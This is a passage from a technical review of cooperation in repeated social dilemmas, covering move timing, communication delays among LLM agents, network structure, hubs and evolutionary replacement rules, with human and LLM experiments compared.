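Payoffs greatly affect cooperation when the game has eight subperiods but have very little effect in continuous time. A researcher who ran only one version could misjudge how much payoffs matter in the other.

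Pairs typically reached mutual cooperation within about three seconds and kept it up until the last few seconds. If one player defected, the other followed after a median of 0.62 seconds. Defectors seldom gained much in so short a time, and 85% of the pairs whose cooperation broke down before the last ten seconds eventually restored it.

Everyone knew when the minute would end, so by the usual backward reasoning cooperation should unravel. Friedman and Oprea explain why it doesn't by assuming that players tolerate small losses. Let $x$ be the payoff for exploiting, $y$ the payoff for mutual defection, and $\tau$ the reaction time as a fraction of the period. A player who cooperates until the other defects, however late that is, loses at most $(x+y-10)\tau$ points compared with the best possible timing. With $x=18$ and $y=4$, that is 0.12 points at human reaction speed but 1.5 points if a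 player has to wait an eighth of the period. Defecting much too early can cost far more. With some further assumptions about when players stop cooperating, the predicted median rate of mutual cooperation is

$$1-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,x}{10-y}\,\tau$$

or zero if this is negative. Many other equilibria are possible, and Friedman and Oprea chose this family partly because it resembled what they had seen. They then tested the formula in new sessions, dividing the minute into anything from 2 to 60 subperiods. Cooperation never got going with 2 or 4 subperiods, rose as they became shorter, and came close to the continuous level with 60. Players in the 60-step version still chose simultaneously within each second. The high cooperation therefore seems to come from fast responses, and does not require players to move at different moments.

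### Delay between LLM agents

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, ran a version of this experiment with language models. Two agents play for 60 simulated seconds, choosing every second whether to cooperate or defect, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents communicate through a server, and a change of move takes effect and becomes visible to the opponent only after a fixed delay. Nishimoto and colleagues tried delays from 0 to 20 seconds, the same for both agents, and ran ten trials per delay. In each trial both agents used the same model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.

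Each agent learns from its prompt about the delay, the current state of play and all changes of move in the past 15 seconds. The only goal stated in the prompt is to maximise the agent's own reward, and the prompt does not suggest exploiting the delay. Before each choice, the agent writes down what it infers about the opponent's personality and what it expects to happen if it cooperates or defects.

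With both models, mutual cooperation in the last 20 seconds of a trial was highest without delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Exploitation, where one agent defects while the other cooperates, followed the opposite pattern. Mutual defection stayed about the same. Nishimoto and colleagues plot these rates as curves without printing the values, so the exact size of the changes is unclear.

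The recovery is unexpected given the human results. If the payoffs are rescaled to Friedman and Oprea's units, their formula gives about 71% mutual cooperation at a 5-second delay, 41% at 10 seconds, 12% at 15 and none at 20. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the formula describes a whole period and not just its end, but they fall steadily as the delay grows.

Nishimoto and colleagues explain the recovery by two opposing effects. A longer delay postpones retaliation, which makes defecting more tempting. But it also slows the chain of retaliation that a defection sets off, so each defection does less damage within the trial. At moderate delays, defecting is already tempting and the chains still run quickly.

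At the 5-second delay, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience...", and then defected. Nishimoto and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent had noticed the slow retaliation and was exploiting it. The agent may also have mistaken a slow connection for a patient opponent, even though the prompt had told it about the delay.

To check their explanation, they built a simple model without a language model. With probability $p$ an agent plays tit-for-tat, and otherwise it defects with probability $\alpha D$, where $D$ is the delay. With $p$ at 0.8 or 0.9 and $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, averages over 500 trials largely reproduced the fall and recovery. The two effects are therefore enough to produce the pattern, but this is weaker evidence that they produced it in the language models, since the pattern appears only for suitable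 values of $p$ and $\alpha$. If $D$ is in seconds, $\alpha D$ reaches 1 at a delay of 5 or 10 seconds and can't rise further, so temptation in the simple model stops growing at about the point where the recovery begins.

The recovery could have other explanations. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect at 20 seconds, the retaliation at about 40, and the response to that only as the trial ends. Long chains of retaliation may be missing because the trials are short. The agents' record also covers only 15 seconds. At delays of 15 seconds or more, an agent's defection has dropped out of the record by the time the opponent's retaliation arrives, so the agent may not connect the two. Tests with longer trials and a longer record would show whether either limit is responsible.

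All the agents in the main experiment also had the same assigned personality, with the highest settings for agreeableness and neuroticism and the lowest for conscientiousness. Nishimoto and colleagues partly attribute the recovery in cooperation to this high agreeableness, which they say made agents cooperate again soon after defecting. Cooperation might not recover at all among less agreeable agents. With ten trials per delay, one personality and two models, the drop at moderate delays is plausible, especially as it agrees with the human data, but the recovery needs replication.

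Delays of this length are realistic. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests agents in games that continue while they think, reports that GPT-6.1-sol takes about 19 seconds per response. An agent this slow would be in a harder position than the agents Nishimoto and colleagues studied, which could still make a new choice every second.

### Move order in LLM games

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had the same LLM agents play the same social dilemma both simultaneously and in turn. Simultaneous play is the default. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) says that earlier simulations of shared resources mostly gave agents equal options and had them decide simultaneously.

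The closest comparison is *DPBench* (2026), based on a classic computer science problem in which philosophers sit around a table and each needs the two forks it shares with its neighbours. If they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat. In one mode of the benchmark, the philosophers act simultaneously. In the other, they act in a fixed order and each sees what the previous one did, so the last philosopher can notice that everyone else is holding a fork and leave its left fork on the table. However, the benchmark tests coordination, and the philosophers have no temptation to defect because none of them gains from a deadlock.

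*ROAR* (2026) compares turn-based with real-time play in a shooting game, using models that can process images. Every model's average score was lower in real time, and the drop was largest on the level that required cooperation. Here too, the agents shared a goal. They did worse because they were too slow, so the result is little evidence of whether they would exploit a slow partner.

Position can affect the outcome even in games without turns. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), two models play a game that rewards choosing the same event, but player A scores more at the opera and player B at the football. Eleven of twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera, whichever model was player A. The opera was also the first option listed, so the cause could be the player's label or the order of the options. An experiment on turn-taking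 would have to rule out both to show that the order of moves had an effect.

Speaking order affects debates between models, although the evidence concerns persuasion, not cooperation. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Early in the debate, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes if the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones if the Democrat did, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) found a more lasting effect, with the agent that opened the debate winning more often than chance, whichever side it argued. In September 2026, *When Order Matters* noted that nobody had yet systematically isolated the effect of speaking order in debates where each agent responds to what came before.

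*Everyone Contributes!* (2025) studies a sequential game in which LLM agents contribute to a common project one after another, each seeing the earlier contributions. In a worked example with three agents, the calculated equilibrium has the first contribute about 27% of the maximum and the other two contribute the maximum, so an agent's contribution depends on its place in the order.

A simulation can have agents act one after another and still model a simultaneous game. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), four agents play a public goods game by going to a separate room one at a time to make their contributions. Their instructions forbid them to engage with one another until the moderator has announced the payoffs. As long as they obey, the game is simultaneous, because no agent knows what the others gave when it chooses its own contribution.

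A simultaneous game can accidentally become sequential if the program adds each answer to a shared history as soon as it arrives, because the second agent then sees the first one's move. Ye and colleagues randomise which agent they query first in each round. This prevents either agent from always being queried first, but it would not stop the second agent from seeing the first one's move.

A model may misunderstand the timing of moves even when the program implements it correctly. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reminds agents in its prompt that the opponent had not yet seen their latest bid when making its own. It also suggests maintaining a cooperative signal for another round. The reminder prevents an agent from mistaking a simultaneous bid for a rejection, but the suggestion encourages patience, which could itself raise cooperation.

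Concordia, a common simulation framework described in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025), makes it easy to vary the timing by offering simultaneous, sequential and fully asynchronous modes. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) propose a reporting standard that uses the same three terms. Researchers would state who acts when, in what order within a step, and whether the program queries the models one at a time or concurrently.

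In asynchronous mode the designer must also decide when each agent becomes active. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) found that LLM agents in a simulated email network reply far too readily, and that the timing of their activity strongly affects traffic across the whole network. It sets that timing with a statistical model in which each message temporarily raises the chance of more messages. In a dilemma, agents that reply too readily could inflate cooperation, because they would retaliate sooner than the people or systems under study.

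## Who interacts with whom

The shape of the network can matter as much as the timing of updates. Besides lattices such as Nowak and May's grid, researchers often simulate small-world and scale-free networks. To build a small-world network, they start with a similarly regular arrangement and replace some of its links with links to random agents, which is called rewiring. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have very many links, while most agents have only two or three. The classic results about these networks come from models in which agents copy successful neighbours, which people and language models may not do.

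### How clusters protect cooperators

Suppose again that cooperating costs $c$ and gives the other player a larger benefit $b$. In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors meet the same mixture of partners and so receive the same benefits on average. Defectors avoid the cost, so they always do better.

On a lattice, agents copy only their neighbours, so a new cooperator always appears next to an existing one. Cooperators therefore end up with more cooperating neighbours than defectors have. On an eight-neighbour grid with $b=10$ and $c=1$, a cooperator on a long straight edge between the two types has five cooperating neighbours and earns $5b-8c=42$. The defector facing it has three and earns $3b=30$, so the cooperators can advance. A lone cooperator earns −8 while each of its neighbours earns 10, so it soon disappears. A cooperator at the corner of a block is also vulnerable, because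 it has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 22, less than the 30 earned by a defector further along the edge.

On a straight edge, cooperators do better whenever $c$ is less than a quarter of $b$. The real limit is lower because edges become ragged, which favours defectors here as in Huberman and Glance's runs. Near the limit, EvoLudo shows a broad stripe of cooperators breaking into small compact clusters that drift, split in two when they grow, and often vanish when they shrink.

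Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, simulated cooperation on a lattice with agents that look at one random neighbour and may copy it if it did better. Cooperators were in the majority when the cost of cooperating was below about 10% of the benefit, and died out when it exceeded 15%. When they survived, they had on average at least three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. Close to the 15% limit, a cluster of cooperators needed about 60 members to survive.

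Researchers disagree about how general this protection is. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) call it an unambiguous conclusion that spatial structure promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although only for a rather small range of costs. Roca and colleagues tried more copying rules and say their results refute several established opinions, including that this effect is robust. Grilo and Correia's averages support Roca and colleagues, because synchronous updating left no cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when agents copied in proportion to payoff.

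Compact clusters may not be necessary for cooperation. Doebeli and Hauert report that cooperators survive over a wider range of costs on random networks where everyone has the same number of links than on lattices. This surprised them because compact clusters are harder to form on such random networks. Part of the benefit that researchers attribute to space may therefore come from having the same few partners every time. To separate the two effects, Roca and colleagues compare each lattice with both a random network of this kind and a well-mixed population.

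### Why a lattice can hurt in the snowdrift game

In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that a lattice often lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game. In their version, the drivers can share the work. Getting home is worth $b$ to each driver, and clearing the snow costs $c$ in total. Two shovellers get $b-c/2$ each, a lone shoveller gets $b-c$, and a driver who lets the other do the work gets $b$. If nobody shovels, both get 0.

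In a well-mixed population where a share $x$ cooperates, a cooperator expects $x(b-c/2)+(1-x)(b-c)$ and a defector expects $xb$. The two are equal when

$$x=1-\frac{c}{2b-c}$$

With $b=4$ and $c=3$, for example, 40% of the population cooperates at equilibrium, and both types earn 1.6 per game. If cooperators fall below that share, they earn more than defectors and become more common again.

Fu and colleagues compared this equilibrium with simulations on an eight-neighbour lattice:

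| Cost ratio $c/(2b-c)$ | Cooperators, well-mixed | Cooperators, lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Over 90% | Nearly all |
| 0.1 to 0.78 | Between 90% and 22% | Lower, often by more than 10 points |
| Above 0.78 | Under 22% | None |

This happens because each player's best move is the opposite of its partner's. With $b=4$ and $c=3$, a lone cooperator among defectors earns 8 while each of its neighbours earns only 4, so isolated cooperators survive and spread. A lone defector among cooperators also earns more than its neighbours, 32 compared with 18.5 each. Because each type does well when surrounded by the other, solid blocks break up into thin, branching threads.

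This pattern gives defectors many cooperators to exploit and cooperators few partners to share the work. When the cost ratio is about 0.32, only half of a cooperator's neighbours on the lattice also cooperate, compared with 68% of its partners in a well-mixed population at equilibrium. At higher ratios, most of a cooperator's neighbours defect.

The upper limit is 0.78 because above it a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors around it. For example, with $b=9$ and $c=8$, the ratio is 0.8. A well-mixed population then has 20% cooperators, but on the lattice a lone cooperator earns 8 and each defector around it earns 9, so even the last scattered cooperators disappear.

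The lattice therefore helps cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma but often hurts them in the snowdrift game. Hauert reports in EvoLudo, his tutorial on the result, that it holds for square, triangular and hexagonal lattices and for both kinds of update timing. Fu and colleagues got the same results with a copying rule that lets agents sometimes imitate a neighbour who did worse.

Other copying rules can remove this reduction in cooperation. Grilo and Correia's averages cover all snowdrift games with payoffs in a certain range, over which the well-mixed equilibrium averages exactly 50% cooperation. Cooperation on their eight-neighbour grid fell below that in only one of the four combinations of copying rule and timing, and by less than a percentage point. Roca and colleagues also cite a 1996 paper by Killingback and Doebeli in which a lattice raised cooperation in an equivalent game. Someone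 who simulates a snowdrift game on a lattice can't predict whether the lattice will raise or lower cooperation without looking at the copying rule.

### Hubs and the way agents count their earnings

In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that scale-free networks, in which a few agents have far more links than the rest, strongly promote cooperation. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* shows the effect on networks of 1,000 agents with an average of four links each. Cooperators could take over the scale-free network but not the regular one, where every agent has the same number of links. A network with more moderate differences in the number of links produced an intermediate result. *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) calls these differences arguably the most important reason complex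 networks help cooperators.

The effect depends on a line of code that adds up each agent's payoffs from all its games. To see why, take a hub with ten neighbours, called leaves, that have no other links. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Five of the leaves cooperate and five defect:

| | Hub's score, added | Hub's score, averaged | Cooperating leaf | Defecting leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
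| Hub cooperates | 15 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hub defects | 30 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If agents add up their payoffs, the hub outscores every leaf whatever it does, because it plays ten times as many games. The leaves therefore copy it. Once they all have, a cooperating hub's score rises to 30, while a defecting hub's falls to 10.

Now suppose the defecting hub is also linked to two cooperating hubs of this kind. It scores 20 and they score 30, so it switches to cooperation. It then scores 6 from those two hubs, while each of its leaves scores 5 by exploiting it, so the leaves switch too. With only one such link, the hub would score 3 after switching and would probably go back to defecting. Links between hubs are therefore important to the mechanism.

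If agents average their payoffs instead, the cooperating hub scores 1.5, less than any of its leaves, so no leaf copies it and it may well copy a defecting leaf. A defecting hub still scores more than its leaves and still converts the cooperators among them.

In Grilo and Correia's simulations on a network with hubs, asynchronous updating (agents updating at different times) greatly raised cooperation when each agent's payoffs were added, but hardly changed it when they were averaged. The hubs helped in this case only when payoffs were added and updating was asynchronous.

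Costs can have a similar effect. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* charges players for each game they play. Hubs promote cooperation when the charge is small but lose this advantage when it is larger. A charge of 2 points per game would lower the cooperating hub's total in the example from 15 to −5, below all its leaves. On a lattice, everyone plays the same number of games, so the same charge would not change who copies whom, as long as agents compare scores by their differences. Roca and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all payoffs leaves some common copying rules unaffected on such networks. This does not hold on a network with hubs, though a modeller who learned it on a lattice could easily assume that it does.

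Results also depend on how the cost of cooperating grows with the number of partners. In *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, cooperators did much better still when each divided one fixed cost among all its neighbours instead of bearing the full cost for each. In that version, a hub can help many partners at the same total cost as helping one.

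Whether to total or average an agent's payoffs depends on what the payoffs represent. Totals suit a simulation of companies, since a company with a thousand customers earns more than one with ten, and competitors may copy it because it is rich. The average result per negotiation is more useful to a user who wants to know whether an AI assistant negotiates well.

### People on two networks

In 2012, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested the effect of hubs on cooperation. They placed 625 people on a 25×25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours at once. Against a cooperating neighbour, cooperation earned 7 and defection earned 10. Against a defecting neighbour, either action earned nothing. The payoffs came from an earlier lattice experiment,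 *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010).

The two networks gave nearly the same result. According to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalyses the data, cooperation started at about 60% and fell to a fairly constant 35% on both.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) offers an explanation by modelling a population of steady cooperators, steady defectors and "moody conditional cooperators", whose response to their neighbours depends on what they did in the previous round. Cooperation is equally common on very different networks and when the population is well mixed. In the classic models, a network matters because agents imitate whoever earns most, but people in these experiments seem to base their choices on other things.

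*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) also supports the finding that lattices do little for human cooperation. The 400 people in its analysis played on lattices that either stayed fixed or changed after each interaction, and they too cooperated much less than the models predict.

### The same experiment with LLM agents

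Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the 2012 experiment with a language model in place of each person, keeping the same networks and payoffs. Before each choice, an agent sees its own and its neighbours' choices and earnings from the previous round. The moves are called green and brown to make the model less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma.

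Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice and got very different levels of cooperation. Versions of the Llama models altered to weaken their safety training also behaved differently from the originals. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its similarity to people on the lattice is therefore partly a result of selection. The network with hubs is a fairer test because they did not use it to choose the model.

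They also ran controls in which the links changed at random every round while each agent kept its number of neighbours. The average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets, were:

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| With hubs, fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, rewired every round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
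| With hubs, rewired every round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

On the fixed networks, the LLM agents reproduced the main human finding. Hubs made a difference of about 2 points for the agents and 4 for people, and in both cases cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Most conditions ran only once, but 20 more runs on the fixed networks gave similar curves.

In the controls, the LLM agents behaved less like people. Rewiring lowered cooperation among people by about 8 points on both networks. Among LLM agents, it lowered cooperation by 5 points on the lattice and raised it by 5 on the network with hubs, leaving a 12-point gap between the two networks. Stable clusters cannot explain this gap, because no neighbourhood lasted longer than a round. The number of neighbours might explain it, since it changes what an agent reads in its prompt, but this is a guess because each control was run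 only once.

The LLM agents were also too much alike. On the lattice, the standard deviation of their individual cooperation rates was less than half the human figure. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared both groups with imaginary players who flip a biased coin set to the human average. On the fixed network with hubs and the rewired lattice, the coin-flippers came closer to the human spread of individual rates than the LLM agents did. (The coin-flippers had the advantage of starting with the right average.)

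The agents also decided differently from people. After defecting on the lattice, they responded to the number of cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players improved the match in some respects but did not correct this difference. The similar averages therefore come from different behaviour, and there is little reason to expect them to stay similar if the experiment changes.

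The program shows each neighbour's earnings rescaled to the viewer's own number of links. If an agent with five neighbours looks at one who has two neighbours and earned 10, the screen shows 25. Agents are in effect comparing average earnings per link, which removes a cooperating hub's influence. The repetition follows the 2012 protocol, so the people in that experiment presumably saw rescaled earnings too. The finding that hubs made no difference is therefore weak evidence against Santos and Pacheco, whose result depends on payoffs being added up across links.

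### NetworkGames

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) reports that network structure does matter for LLM agents. In the main experiment, 50 agents running on a small Llama model (three billion parameters) play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 20 rounds, choosing separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour. Each agent has one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and sees its opponent's type, the history of their games and the share of its neighbours that cooperated in the previous round.

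Qiu measures cooperation as the share of links on which both agents cooperate. The table gives this share for three runs that started from different random numbers, and for two larger networks:

| Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | 100 agents | 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, four links each | 47.8% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Small-world, 10% rewired | 45.6% | 62.7% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 49.8% |
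| Small-world, 50% rewired | 36.7% | 58.1% | 47.8% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 46.5% | 47.0% |

The share of cooperative choices is higher than the share of mutual cooperation because it also counts cooperators whose partners defected. Inferred from the average payoffs in the first run, it was about 67% on the regular network and 58% on the small-world network with 50% rewiring.

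Cooperation was highest on the regular network in all five columns, and more rewiring always meant less cooperation, though the difference was only 0.3 points with 300 agents. This consistency is some evidence of a real effect, but cooperation on the regular network varied by 17 points between the first three runs, more than the gap between any two networks within a run. Two other small models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, cooperated far less, and rewiring changed their cooperation by only about one point. The Gemma model cooperated most on the scale-free network.

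The paper's own measurements contradict Qiu's explanation that tightly knit neighbourhoods keep defection from spreading, while random shortcuts let it spread. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, was 0.09 on the regular network, the lowest of the four networks, and 0.34 on the small-world network with 10% rewiring. The regular network was evidently closer to a random network in which every agent has four links than to a lattice. It also had almost the same average distance between agents as the small-world network with 50% rewiring, yet these two networks had the largest difference in cooperation in the first run. That difference may come from the unequal number of links per agent on the rewired network, or from which personalities happened to end up next to each other.

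The personalities strongly affect cooperation. In two-player matches, "Feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "Thinking" types 22%. Without personalities in the prompt, cooperation fell to 7%. Removing the history of play hardly changed the average, so these agents seem to respond much more to their assigned personality than to their partner's past moves.

This also affects Qiu's experiment with hubs. In scale-free networks, the tenth of agents with the most links received the same personality, either the sociable "Consul" or the dominant "Commander":

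| Personality of the hubs | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | 100 agents | 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 43.8% | 56.5% | 49.2% | 46.0% | 46.2% |
| Consul | 67.5% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Commander | 28.0% | 36.8% | 27.5% | 31.0% | 38.8% |

The gap between the two kinds of hub is at least 22 points in every column, which makes it much more reliable than the effect of rewiring. But part of the gap follows directly from the design. The Consul's prompt describes it as valuing harmony and cooperation, and hubs take part in a large share of all links, so their behaviour would change the measured rate even if no other agent reacted to it. To find out how much other agents follow the hubs, Qiu would need to count only links between ordinary agents, or give the same personalities to agents with few links for comparison.

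### Whether the two LLM studies agree

With Llama 4, cooperation was slightly higher on the fixed network with hubs than on the lattice, while in Qiu's experiments it was 6 to 10 points lower on the scale-free network than on the regular one. Neither result overturns the other, because the studies used different models, numbers of agents and measures of cooperation, and only Qiu's agents could treat each neighbour differently. Nobody has run one study's agents in the other's design.

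The most useful result for reconciling these findings comes from a test in which Qiu removed the prompt lines that tell agents how their neighbours behaved. Cooperation dropped to 23–25% on all four networks, and the differences between the networks almost disappeared. Without those lines, an agent knows nothing about the network and is just playing several separate two-player games. The network's shape therefore affected behaviour in this experiment through those lines.

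In the classic models, clusters and hubs protect cooperators by changing which strategies agents copy. Qiu's agents keep the same personalities throughout and never see their neighbours' total earnings. The agents of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues do see earnings and could imitate their most successful neighbour, but the program doesn't require them to. Neither study therefore shows whether clusters or hubs would protect cooperative AI assistants if users kept switching to whichever assistant did best for their neighbours.

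## How successful strategies spread

If users keep switching to whichever assistant did best for the people around them, the exact way they switch matters. A simulation's replacement rule specifies this, and rules that look almost the same can give opposite results with the same network and payoffs.

### The main replacement rules

In birth-death updating, the program picks one agent to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour of the parent. In a well-mixed population, all agents are neighbours, so the rule becomes the Moran process that Willis and colleagues used in 2025.

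In death-birth updating, a random agent dies first, and its neighbours then compete to fill the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness.

In proportional imitation, a randomly chosen agent adopts a strategy from among its own and those of all its neighbours, with probability proportional to fitness. In pairwise imitation, the rule used in the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, agent $i$ compares itself with only one other agent, $j$, and copies $j$'s strategy with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(\pi_j-\pi_i)})$.

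Each rule could describe real users of AI assistants. Death-birth updating resembles a user cancelling a subscription for an unrelated reason and then asking friends what they use. Birth-death updating more closely resembles a satisfied user persuading a random friend to switch.

In the first three rules, an agent with payoff $\pi$ has fitness $1-w+w\pi$, where $w$ sets how much the game affects fitness. Most of the mathematics assumes weak selection, meaning that $w$ is close to 0. At $w=0.01$, for example, payoffs of 4 and 1 give fitnesses of 1.03 and 1.00, so the agent with the higher payoff is only 3% more likely to reproduce. The justification is that a single game is one of many things that affect an agent's success.

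### When a network favours cooperators

In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) studied agents that always cooperate or always defect. A cooperator loses $c$ in payoff for each of its $k$ neighbours, and each neighbour gains $b$. The researchers calculated the probability that a single cooperator among $N-1$ defectors eventually takes over the population. If payoffs had no effect, this would be $1/N$, so they say selection favours cooperation when the probability exceeds $1/N$. In a population of 100, selection can therefore favour cooperation even if cooperation dies out almost 99% of the time when it starts with a single cooperator.

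Death-birth updating favours cooperation if $b/c>k$, and proportional imitation does if $b/c>k+2$. Birth-death updating never favours it.

In a simple example, agents sit on a ring and each has two neighbours, with $b=3$ and $c=1$. One long stretch of the ring cooperates and the rest defects. A cooperator inside the stretch earns $2\times3-2=4$, and a cooperator at its edge earns 1. The defector next to that edge earns 3, and defectors farther away earn 0. Each border between cooperators and defectors can move only if one of the two agents beside it changes strategy.

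- Death-birth: if the edge defector dies, a cooperator with 1 competes for the place against a defector with 0. If the edge cooperator dies, a cooperator with 4 competes against a defector with 3. Cooperators have the advantage both times.
- Proportional imitation: the edge defector sees scores of 1, 3 and 0. The only cooperator's score is below average, so the defector copies it less than a third of the time. The edge cooperator sees 4, 1 and 3. The defector's 3 is above average, so the cooperator switches more than a third of the time. Defectors gain ground.
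- Birth-death: the border moves when one of the two edge agents reproduces into the other's place. The cooperator has 1 and the defector has 3, so defectors gain ground.

Pairwise imitation, like birth-death, compares the two edge agents and favors the defector. With $\beta=1$ and these payoffs, the edge cooperator copies the edge defector in 88% of their comparisons, and the reverse happens in 12%. Raising the benefit $b$ does not help cooperation, because the edge cooperator earns $b-2c$ and the edge defector earns $b$, so the gap is always $2c$.

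A similar argument works for networks with more links. Under weak selection, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator than a defector does among its $k-1$ neighbours outside the contested place. In death-birth updating, the cooperator therefore gains an extra $b$ but bears a cost of $ck$. In birth-death updating, the two competitors are each other's neighbours, so the defector also benefits from the cooperator it is competing with, which cancels the extra $b$ and leaves only the cost. Proportional imitation works like death-birth updating on a network where each agent is also linked to itself. Ohtsuki and colleagues count such a link twice, so $k$ becomes $k+2$.

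In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) showed that birth-death updating does not favour cooperation, however cooperators and defectors are initially arranged, if selection is weak and everyone has the same number of neighbours.

The step at which fitness counts matters more than the order of birth and death, so the names of the rules are slightly misleading. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also considers rules in which unfit agents are more likely to die. Selection never favours cooperation if fitness affects the first step, when an agent is chosen from the whole population. If fitness instead affects the second step, when an agent is chosen from among neighbours, selection favours cooperation under the same condition as in death-birth updating, whether it influences reproduction or death.

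Real populations do not strictly alternate births and deaths in either order. *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) therefore uses death-birth updating in a fraction $\delta$ of steps and birth-death in the rest. For the game above, the general condition for favoring cooperation becomes $b/c>k/\delta$. On the ring with $b/c=3$, this requires more than two thirds of the steps to be death-birth. Only pure birth-death updating rules out cooperation at every benefit, but the required benefit becomes very large as $\delta$ approaches zero.

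These conditions are approximations for weak selection and populations much larger than $k$. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked them in simulations with 100 and 500 agents at $w=0.01$. Selection favoured cooperators only when the ratio exceeded $k$, and in some cases, especially on irregular networks with many links, the ratio had to be noticeably higher than $k$.

Stronger selection can change the results. Fu and colleagues found that, under a form of pairwise imitation, cooperators survived on an eight-neighbour lattice when the benefit was only about seven times the cost. Survival is a weaker requirement than taking over, but the weak-selection result would have suggested that cooperators had no chance.

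In a large well-mixed population with two strategies, Zukewich and colleagues found a negligible difference between birth-death and death-birth updating. But *Nonequivalence of updating rules in evolutionary games under high mutation rates* reports a well-mixed public goods game with punishment in which switching from birth-death to death-birth updating changes the population from mostly defecting to mostly cooperative. That model has more than two strategies, as simulations of LLM agents often do, and a high mutation rate.

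### A test with people

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) tested the condition $b/c>k$ on people. In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds on rings, with two neighbours each and $b/c=6$. Cooperation stayed high when players kept their places and declined when the program shuffled them every round.

They then recruited 1,163 people online and tried every combination of 2, 4 or 6 neighbours with a ratio of 2, 4 or 6. After an early adjustment, cooperation held steady over the rest of the 15 rounds when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and kept falling otherwise. In the networks where cooperation held steady, cooperators formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperation again declined when players were shuffled.

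Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments found no benefit from networks because their payoffs did not meet the condition. For payoffs that do not split into a cost and a benefit, they replace $b/c$ with

$$\frac{T+R-P-S}{T+P-R-S}$$

where $T$ is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for being exploited. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give 7/3, which is enough for a ring with two neighbours but for no network where everyone has three or more. A simulation that uses these payoffs on a four-neighbour lattice should not expect the network to help, even with death-birth updating.

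In the large 2012 experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, cooperation fell to about 35%, even though the payoffs give a ratio of 5.67, well above the four neighbours each player had on the lattice. Rand and colleagues point out that the experiment ran only once on each network, and that its teenage players may have experimented more. Neither point explains why the LLM agents of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also cooperated so little with the same payoffs, since those agents repeated the game on fixed networks 20 more times. A ratio above the number of neighbours is evidently not enough to sustain cooperation if agents don't copy successful neighbours.

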